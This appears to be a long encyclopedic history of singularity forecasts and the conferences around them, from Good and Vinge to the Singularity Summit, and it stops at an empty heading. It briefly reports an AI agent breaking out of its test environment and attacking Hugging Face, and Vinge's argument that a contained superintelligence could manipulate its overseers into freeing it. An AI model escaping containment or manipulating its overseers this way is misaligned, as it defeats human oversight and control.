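# Singularity conferences and expectations of human-level machine intelligence

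## The singularity idea, its community, and how a conference can change expectations

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machines smarter than people drive change that earlier people could not predict or follow. In most versions of the idea, AI first reaches human-level machine intelligence, meaning it can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person. It then reaches superintelligence, far surpassing the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea goes back to a few remarks and papers from the 1950s and 1960s, got its current name in the 1980s and 1990s, and reached a wide audience in 2005 through a book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

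Since the 1990s a small community of technologists, investors, philosophers and writers has met at conferences to discuss the singularity. Some of them later founded or funded AI companies, or ran organisations that warn against what those companies are building. Participants and critics have therefore credited or blamed the conferences for much of what followed. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because people who read the same books and live in the same few cities might well have met anyway.

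### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, first presented his argument about machine intelligence at conferences, in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting the following January. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell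 them how to keep it under control.

Good was partly answering an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted this for a machine of ordinary ability, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He offered no evidence for the factor of two, and his argument depends heavily on it, because the intelligence explosion starts only if the step from human level to well beyond it is cheap.

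Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He was more accurate about its design, expecting a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, somewhat as a child does, and handle ordinary language with ease.

### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his essays, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published attempt to write about the singularity. People cite the version he presented ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993.

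*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might link people and computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady improvement.

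Vinge took the word "singularity" from Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with the physicist and mathematician John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, because people cannot model what minds greater than their own will do. He described science-fiction writers who extrapolated as carefully as they could and quite soon ran into an opaque wall, beyond which the future was unknowable.

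He also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine. If you were shut in your house, he argued, with little contact with masters outside who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. He also thought that building in strict rules would fail, because they would make a machine less able than one without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

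In the paper, Vinge also explained how he could be wrong. He reported that most participants at a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992 thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, which could mean the computers of the day were ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and there might never be a singularity. He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

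### Kurzweil's curve and its dates

Kurzweil also arrives at a singularity, by extrapolating a graph of technological progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money, so the acceleration itself increases. Each method eventually reaches its limit (he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019), and another takes over. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

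Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level machine intelligence and the singularity. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. To pass, a machine must converse in text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, and Kurzweil treats this as proof of human-level intelligence. He gives 2029 as the date. He expects the singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence by merging with their machines.

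*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it will then add 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10²⁶. At the same level of spending, the world would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year, which Kurzweil judges disruptive enough to call the singularity.

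The last step is the weak one. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why matching the whole human race every year in the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption, or why the threshold should be a billion. Kurzweil chose that number; it does not follow from the hardware curve. His later statements support this, because the factor shrank while the year remained 2045. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him on a billionfold multiplication of intelligence. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has "many millions-fold", in a passage reproduced in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. The Romanian outlet Mediafax, in *„Profetul” singularității*, notes that the sequel also keeps his 2029 date.

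Kurzweil admits that computing power is not enough without the right software. In 2005 he expected the missing understanding to come from brain scanning, whose resolution he saw doubling every year, and so he expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The language models that arrived in the 2020s came instead from training neural networks on text, so even if 2029 turns out to be a good guess, brain scanning will not have been the reason.

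### Where the three accounts differ

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil make different arguments, and refuting one would not necessarily refute the others. People often conflate them, partly because Vinge quotes Good and Kurzweil quotes both.

Good argued that if a machine outdoes people at everything, it also outdoes them at designing machines, which holds whether computers are improving quickly or slowly. Kurzweil's law assumes that a century-old trend will continue through the work of people and companies, and doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself. A long stall in hardware would undermine Kurzweil's dates and Vinge's time window but not Good's reasoning. Evidence that each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last would weaken Good's argument the most.

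Good, Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about what would follow. For Vinge, the singularity is the point where prediction fails. Kurzweil argues that growth stays finite, with no mathematical break, and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He thinks one can say meaningful things about life afterwards, and he describes it at length. The three also differ on what would happen to humans. Good imagines a machine that people instruct and, with luck, control. Vinge expects control to fail and treats human extinction as one possible result. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology into a civilisation that he still regards as human, so the question of who controls whom mostly disappears, though he grants that the singularity would amplify destructive inclinations too.

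These differences affected the conferences. The same audience could include people who meant different things by "singularity". Those who took Kurzweil's view had reason to prepare for abundance and long life and perhaps to invest, while those who took Vinge's had reason to worry.

### The community

The audience was small at first and much of it was online. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence, ran an email list called Extropians. In September 1998 Vinge joined a debate there about his idea. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes posts by the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute,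 the nonprofit that ran the Singularity Summit from 2006. When Kurzweil put a summary of his coming book on the web in 2001, Molloy pasted the whole text into an email to the list in case the original disappeared (*Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, 2001).

Three other groups overlapped with the transhumanists: AI researchers, writers and investors. The researchers wanted to build general intelligence at a time when most of their field worked on single tasks and thought the larger aim premature or a little embarrassing. They later adopted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that can handle a wide range of tasks and learn new ones. The writers included Vinge and Broderick. Investors did not join in large numbers until the 2000s. The most prominent was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal.

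These writers on the singularity read each other. Vinge's 1993 bibliography includes Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler, and Kurzweil's 2005 chapter names Good, Vinge, Moravec and Broderick. Vinge relied on Moravec for his estimate of when hardware would match the brain. Several people in this circle expected enormous change by about 2030, but their estimates were not independent, so a newcomer at one of their meetings would have heard more agreement than the evidence justified.

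### The word in 2026

The word "singularity" has since spread beyond that community. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the remark alongside news that an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk agreed with Altman on X, but Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. Jackson said that escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but that an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

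In June 2025 Altman had published a blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", in which the change comes gradually and each new ability soon feels routine. Jackson can name something that has not happened yet, but a gradual singularity has no clear threshold, so it is much harder to say what would show Altman to be wrong. Altman also has a product to sell. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts the gentle version with Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. That description is much closer to Vinge's account. Mathematically, at least, Kurzweil's smooth curve is closer to Altman's version, so people were still confusing the three accounts sixty years after Good. By November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) was offering business readers the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers on the singularity.

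### What a promise does

Since the early 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied how forecasts of this sort affect what people do, mostly leaving aside whether the forecasts are true. They use "expectation" to mean a publicly stated claim about a future technology that guides what people fund, study and build now.

In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente explained how a promise about a technology becomes a requirement. Somebody claims that a technology will be able to do a certain thing. If funders and colleagues find the claim credible, it brings its makers money, recruits and the legitimacy to work for years on something that does not exist yet. Once others start to plan around the promise, those who made it have to deliver or explain themselves, and competitors who never made it find that they must pursue it too, for fear of being late. *The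 Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 paper by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, drew the growing research together. It describes expectations as performative, which means that an expectation can help bring about what it describes because people act on it. Even so, plenty of promises have drawn money for a decade and come to nothing.

Kurzweil himself supplies a good example, Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and chip makers then planned on the doubling. Each company expected its rivals to keep to that schedule, so it spent what was needed to keep up, and engineers who fell behind had to explain why. Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, described the law as "a set of industry expectations and goals".

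Kurzweil quotes Isaac but disagrees. He plotted 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century and found that speed for a given price was already doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, long before there was a Moore's law to set expectations. This is a real objection to the idea that expectations created the whole trend, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a shared timetable, once it existed, kept the chip industry's pace so regular. Expectations of human-level machines may likewise follow progress in AI, feed it, or both.

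Good anticipated some of this. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he allowed that it might be a million times as harmful. Yet he doubted that anyone would advance even a thousandth of Keynes's worth before the machine existed. He thought the money would follow impressive feats by people and computers working together, and that nobody would be designing the machine until many people had "talked big".

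### How a conference can act

Conferences are where much of the big talking happens, and they can change expectations in four ways.

Conference organisers frame the question that participants discuss. Thinking Machines called its 1992 workshop "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which left participants to argue about method and date. Vinge noticed this and remarked drily that the participants were not especially supportive of the arguments against machine intelligence.

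That remark is also about who attended, which organisers control through invitations, prices and reputation. A meeting on the singularity attracts people who already take it seriously, so any show of hands there is subject to a selection effect, because people are in the sample partly for the beliefs the poll measures. But this selection is also useful, because it brings together people who are each the only one in their department or firm with such interests.

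A conference can introduce people with projects to people with money. This is the most valuable service it offers to a field that ordinary grant committees will not fund. It is also the worst documented, because the introductions happen informally, at events such as dinners.

A conference can also leave behind proceedings, an open letter, a list of principles or a pledge of funds. Vinge's paper appeared in a NASA conference publication, available from the agency's technical reports server. NASA had not endorsed the paper, but "a paper at a NASA symposium" sounds more authoritative than "an essay by a novelist", and Kurzweil used nearly the first description when he cited it.

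### Three tests of influence

Claims that a conference mattered usually come from attendees, often from organisers who needed to raise money for the next one. Three questions help to assess such claims.

A conference can have influenced a forecast only if it came first, although coming first does not prove influence. РИА Новости, the Russian state news agency, quotes Kurzweil on this in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). He recalls that after he first named 2029, in 1999, Stanford organised a conference of a thousand people to discuss whether the date was realistic. They concluded that what he predicted would happen but would take a hundred years. If he remembers correctly, his forecast prompted the conference, which did not change it.

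Another kind of evidence is confirmation from documents or participants. The strongest is a grant agreement, a dated email or an acknowledgement in a paper. Testimony is stronger when both sides of a meeting give it separately, or when the witness gains nothing by it. Kurzweil's Stanford story falls short because it rests on his memory alone, more than a quarter of a century later, and in it he was right and a thousand people were supposedly wrong.

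The hardest question is whether the outcome would probably have happened without the conference. The answer is always a judgement, but it helps to know whether the investor and the founder already had friends in common, and whether investors who attended no such events made the same bet that year. If neither is true, the case that the conference made a difference is stronger.

Vinge's symposium shows how the three questions can be used together. It took place twelve years before *The Singularity Is Near*, and Kurzweil's chapter cites Vinge's paper and quotes a long passage from it, so both the timing and the documents suggest that the symposium influenced him. But the chapter also cites Vinge's 1983 *Omni* article and his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and Kurzweil could have taken the word "singularity" from either. He had also already forecast machines far beyond human intelligence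 in a book that he dates to 1989. He would very likely have written about accelerating technology without the 1993 NASA symposium, whose contribution was plausibly to give him a respectable source to cite.

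## Transhumanist and nanotechnology meetings of the 1990s and the US government workshop of 2001

The Extropians, whose email list took up Vinge's idea in 1998, also met at five conferences in California between 1994 and 2001. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate, ran the conferences through his Extropy Institute. More and a friend who called himself Tom Morrow chose the name in contrast to entropy, the tendency of everything to run down (Farman, 2022, *Transhumanism*). Most members wanted governments not to interfere with new technology.

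The institute was small and poor. When a journalist from the Observer visited in 1995, it consisted of an office upstairs in More's apartment. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 on the mailing list, and More admitted that the institute was just scraping by. More (1997) promised anyone who came to the third conference "a couple of hundred other people who don't think your ideas are crazy". He was promoting the event, but his figure was probably not far off, since a speaker at the fifth conference put the attendance at about 150.

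### The Extro conferences

The Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* gives the programmes but misprints the start date of the first conference. The correct date can be inferred from Whitaker (1994), *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, an invitation to a party on the eve of the event.

| Conference | Date and place | Keynote speaker | Machine intelligence on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
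| Extro 1 | 30 April–1 May 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec | Keynote on the future of robots |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky | Keynote on Freud as an AI theorist |
| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity |
| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999, Berkeley | Max More | Little; the theme was biotechnology, though Vinge gave a talk |
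| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil | Keynote on the singularity, and panels on superintelligence |

AI never took up most of the program at these weekend meetings. Speakers also covered ageing, gene patents, online privacy, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared progress in robotics to animal evolution. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) he likened the best existing robots to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power during the 1990s should make reptile-like robots possible. Over the next half-century he expected robots that learn like mammals, then model the world like primates, and eventually reason like humans. He therefore expected human-level machines by about 2044, well after the latest date Vinge gave for superhuman ones, though both men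 based their dates on the growth of computer hardware.

The 1997 panel was more pessimistic. Minsky, a founder of AI, sat with Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, and two others. *EXTRO-3* (Reynolds 1997), an attendee's report to the email list, has the heading "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)" and sums up the panel's message as "We're not getting anywhere". Minsky said the singularity would come once a machine could design a better machine of its own kind faster than people could, which is close to Good's argument. Hanson disagreed, though Reynolds doesn't record why. Merkle suggested solving the problem with nanotechnology, and Reynolds could not tell whether he was joking. Despite the panel's pessimism, Reynolds thought Minsky's condition could hardly be far off, because computers were already doing much of the work of designing computers.

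Kurzweil opened Extro 5 in 2001 with a preview of *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out four years later. *Live from Extro-5* (2001), by Reason's science correspondent Ronald Bailey, reports his predictions. He predicted that by 2020, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. By 2030, tiny devices in the bloodstream would scan living brains and expand human intelligence a millionfold or more. By 2040, the biological part of a person's thinking would hardly matter. Bailey wrote that superhuman AI "should come online sometime during the next four decades", but gave no reason.

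The Extropians argued about how the change would unfold. Some expected a "hard take-off", in which a single self-improving computer would reach superhuman intelligence very quickly. Others expected a "soft take-off", in which superhuman intelligence would emerge from many systems that people had developed to enhance themselves, and would fit into the existing world. The difference matters for safety because people would have little time in a hard take-off to correct a machine that had the wrong aims.

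A panel on Saturday morning discussed how to make superintelligence "friendly". The speakers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart. Sandberg defined friendliness as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, and the panel considered software design features that might ensure it. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, one of the conference's sponsors, had already written guidelines on the subject.

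More also had a political purpose. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in Wired that people should give up some lines of research in biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. The Extropy Institute called Extro 5 part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against such views. Kurzweil replied to Joy that the dangerous technologies and the useful ones are the same, and that people would develop defences, much as they had against computer viruses. Bailey asked who in the audience had heard of their opponents' main idea, the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology must be proved safe before anyone sells it. Fewer than ten people raised their hands.

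### What came of the contacts

Several Extro speakers later organised or supported other meetings. Five years before the first Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were on the same Extro programme, and Yudkowsky's institute and Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, were paying sponsors. Smart later ran the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford. Peter Voss spoke on the AI panel in 1997 and on a panel about investing, where he advised people to put their money into their own companies. He later founded a company to build general AI.

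The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke for the World Transhumanist Association at Extro 4 in Berkeley in 1999, on a panel with More, Sandberg and Christine Peterson. He later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg joined him. Farman writes that the association grew out of the Extropy Institute's dissolution in 1998, but the institute was still holding conferences in 1999 and 2001. Bostrom had co-founded the association before Extro 4, so the conference cannot have inspired it, though his talk there shows he was in contact with the Californians.

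The programmes show that these people spoke at the same events, but not that they first met there. The email list had hundreds of readers by 1995, and Hanson organised a debate there on Vinge's idea in 1998 without a conference. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) lists everyone he invited, including Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec, More, Sandberg and I. J. Good, and anyone else could join in. Most of those who met at Extro 5 could have found each other online, and some already had. The conferences probably helped newcomers more.

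### Nanotechnology as a precedent

Drexler, the keynote speaker in 1997, had described what he called molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms exactly where an engineer wanted them. Also in 1986, he and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for this technology, and the institute began holding conferences in 1989.

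The Foresight Institute and the Extropians drew on some of the same people. Foresight announced Minsky, Drexler, Merkle and Gayle Pergamit for a 1997 gathering of its senior associates in Palo Alto, and all four were also on that year's Extro programme. Foresight also gave a platform to sceptics such as Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was due to give the keynote at its fifth conference. An attendee who had lunch with Drexler at Extro 3 wrote in *my EXTRO 3 perspective* that Drexler did not share Smalley's objections but agreed that the talk would be interesting.

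In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. By the initiative's count, federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in the 2000 fiscal year to about $460 million in 2001 and about $860 million in 2003. The initiative defined nanotechnology as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 billionths of a metre in size. That included much existing chemistry, physics and materials science, and most of the scientists who received the money were not trying to build Drexler's machines.

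Some scientists rejected any association with Eric Drexler. Richard Smalley argued that a machine could not place single atoms because its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too bulky and would stick to whatever they carried. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already assemble molecules precisely. The two published their last exchange in Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December 2003. Two days later President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Foresight Institute had wanted Congress to order a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. The act instead ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, a process chemists already used, in which molecules arrange themselves.

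The historian Patrick McCray calls people like Drexler "visioneers" because they combine a sweeping vision of the future with technical work and tireless promotion. His 2012 book *The Visioneers* credits them with helping to build public interest in nanotechnology and a community around it. That is a smaller claim than saying that Foresight's conferences produced the federal budget. The timing is consistent with the larger claim, since the conferences began eleven years before the initiative, but laboratories were also making progress that would have attracted funders anyway. By 1990 IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name in single xenon atoms, and Smalley won his prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Without Drexler there would probably still have been a federal programme, though perhaps later, smaller or under another name.

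Drexler's supporters had helped make nanotechnology famous, but other people then received the money and decided what the word meant. This was a mixed precedent for anyone hoping to promote human-level machine intelligence in the same way.

### The workshop on converging technologies

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser for nanotechnology, and his colleague William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist, edited the workshop's 2002 report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*.

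CNET described the participants as technology leaders from government, universities and private industry. Contributors to the report included Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House; Phillip Bond, an under secretary of commerce; James Spohrer of IBM; and James Canton, a business futurist. They were better connected than anyone who had spoken at an Extro conference. Their topics ranged from human cognition and communication to health and national security.

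Much of the report resembled Extropian thinking. Its contributors discussed fast, direct connections between brains and machines, and longer-lasting bodies that would be easier to repair. A notice on Foresight's website, *Converging Technologies report garners more attention*, highlighted the idea of people "linking their brains together" to form a collective intelligence. The website filed the notice under "courageously-extended-necks". The report's four fields also matched the Extropy Institute's interests. The institute's introduction to Extro 3 in 1997 had listed genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, and connections between nerves and computers as ways for people to gain control over their own biology. Kurzweil's 2001 talk relied on the same combination.

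The resemblance is weaker on machine intelligence. The editors' summary describes robots and software agents that are more useful because they work on principles compatible with human goals and personality. These machines remain people's assistants, and the editors did not forecast when machines would surpass humans. They promised improvements in people themselves within a couple of decades, if the country invested properly. This was closer to Vinge's route to superhuman intelligence through closer links between people and computers than to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

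The report's resemblance to transhumanist ideas does not show that its organisers borrowed them. They had a respectable source for the idea of convergence in the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had argued for the unity of the sciences in an influential 1998 book. At least one Extropian was surprised by the report. In July 2002 Davis posted the link to the email list in a message titled *ConvergingTechnologies* (Davis 2002) and asked, "Anybody else seen this?" He had read only the titles. CNET reported doubts about whether the report's promises could ever come true, and said it was unclear whether anyone would follow its recommendations.

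### Did the ideas steer public money?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who reads futurist hopes as a form of apocalyptic belief, makes the strongest case that they entered American policy. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) argues that the workshop and its successors were greatly influenced by the belief that people would upload, or copy, their minds into computers or join their brains to advanced computers. As evidence, Geraci points to the editors' introduction, which calls for making human enhancement a national priority at all levels of education, and to Bainbridge, who ran a programme at the National Science Foundation and was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wants to make mind uploading possible. Bainbridge's membership documents what one official believed, but the group dates from around 2008, and membership does not show which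 grants he approved or why.

Geraci makes a much bolder claim, that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. He gives no figures and cites no source. Congress did invite Kurzweil to speak in favour of the 2003 nanotechnology bill, and he told the members that humans are the species that "inherently seeks to extend our own horizons". But according to the initiative's own figures, annual spending had already nearly doubled between 2001 and 2003, and Kurzweil did not testify until April 2003. Spending then took about six more years to double again. The claim would be easier to defend if the "others" included Roco and the chemists, but it would then no longer be about futurists.

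Geraci is more accurate about the act's wording when he notes that worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines made their way into the final bill. The act requires the national programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Federal law now included some of the futures that Extropians had debated in hotel ballrooms, but as concerns to watch, and the act did not set up a programme to build such machines.

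No known budget line or grant programme can be traced to the 2001 workshop's report, and Geraci names none. Roco and Bainbridge did publish a second volume in 2006, and Geraci finds the vocabulary of "converging technologies" in European technology assessment. In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published a report on nanotechnology that cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. By then the nanotechnology initiative had been funded for seven years.

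## The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012, and its sale to Singularity University

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who had both been on the programme of Extro 5 five years earlier, spoke there. The audience was about twelve times as large as Extro 5's. According to *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's archive of the talks, the founders were Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute ran a Summit every year until 2012, when it sold the event.

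### Seven meetings

Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, organised the Stanford meeting with Kurzweil. The university's Symbolic Systems Program and CSLI, a centre for the study of language, hosted it, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006). Admission was free, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) listed about 1,800 seats. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blogger who counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list.

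Most of the later meetings lasted two days, and from 2009 they alternated between the Bay Area and New York. The institute began charging for admission in 2008, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of its tax filings. A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009, and Myers (2009) put that year's audience at more than 800 in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes. By 2012 a two-day pass cost $795, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. No paying audience on record was as large as the free one at Stanford, so the claim in *SIAI* that the 2010 meeting was reportedly the largest so far is doubtful.

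Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, wrote in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that about 1,000 people normally attended the Summit and that it had been covered by TIME, Scientific American, Forbes, Wired, the New York Times and the radio network NPR. TIME's cover story on the singularity, which described the previous summer's Summit, appeared in February 2011, though MIRI dates it to 2010.

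Two London hedge-fund managers told Myers in 2009 that they had flown in for the weekend because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. In 2012 Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist writing in Mic's *Human Immortality*, saw several hundred people in the hall. Most commonly they were white men between 20 and 40 with some technical background, along with a smaller group of bloggers, journalists and life coaches.

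### Why a small institute ran a popular conference

The Singularity Institute wanted to ensure that the first machines more intelligent than people would be good for humanity. In early 2011 it was spending roughly $500,000 a year, and about $250,000 of its previous year's income had come from Thiel, according to notes Holden Karnofsky (2011) made of a conversation with its staff. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which advises donors on charities, was deciding what to tell people who already gave to the institute.

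The institute wrote in its plan that it ran the Summit because the event spread the core message, raised money, and sometimes brought new researchers to the problem. The 2007 meeting cost $101,577, and the Summit did not make a surplus until 2010. In 2011 staff told Karnofsky that it was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The institute hoped to attract corporate sponsors and to expand abroad, perhaps to Australia, if it could do so at a profit.

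There is less evidence that the Summit found researchers. The plan mentions three speakers who went on to do relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. The institute later traced its staff to other sources. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits Vassar with building a local community in New York from 2006 and 2007, whose early members included Carl Shulman, Amy Willey and Jasen Murray, all later employees. A programme for visiting fellows did the same in the Bay Area. Willey then organised the last three Summits, so in her case the local group supplied an organiser for the conference.

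Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor, made a more modest case for the Summit in an interview for GiveWell (2011). He thought it was a valuable venue for discussing these ideas and passing them on.

### What the talks were about

MIRI's archive gives the title of every talk. The table uses these titles to show how the programme changed, with each of 126 talks placed under one subject heading. Where a title is unclear, the heading is based on the speaker's field. The table leaves out panels, debates, interviews, introductions and Kurzweil's brief follow-up in 2006. "Danger and safety" means talks on what could go wrong or how to prevent it. "Brain and mind" includes attempts to enhance or copy them.

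| Year and city | Talks | Machine intelligence | Danger and safety | Brain and mind | Longevity, medicine, biology | Economics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Stanford | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2007, San Francisco | 19 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2008, San Jose | 13 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2009, New York | 26 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2010, San Francisco | 20 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
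| 2011, New York | 23 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2012, San Francisco | 14 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the first two years, 60 per cent of the talks were about machine intelligence or its dangers. From 2008 the share was 29 per cent, and a third of the talks were about brains, bodies or medicine, none of which had featured before. Someone else would sort a few of these titles differently, but counting the talks on copying or rebuilding the brain as machine intelligence would raise the later share only to about 35 per cent.

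The programme widened in the year the institute started selling tickets. A wider programme was probably easier to sell, but the field also had few speakers on general AI, and several of them came back repeatedly. By 2010 the topics included a mouse that regrows tissue, the intelligence of parrots, and the boundary between life and death. That year's speakers also included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind later in the year.

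The institute could fill a hall with people interested in the future, but it found few outsiders to speak about the problem it existed to solve. Only eleven of the 126 talks had danger or safety as their main subject. Six of these came after 2008, and the institute's own staff gave five of them. Yudkowsky and the researcher Anna Salamon gave two each, and the new director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave one. David Hanson, a maker of humanlike robots, gave the sixth.

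### Eminent speakers and what their presence meant

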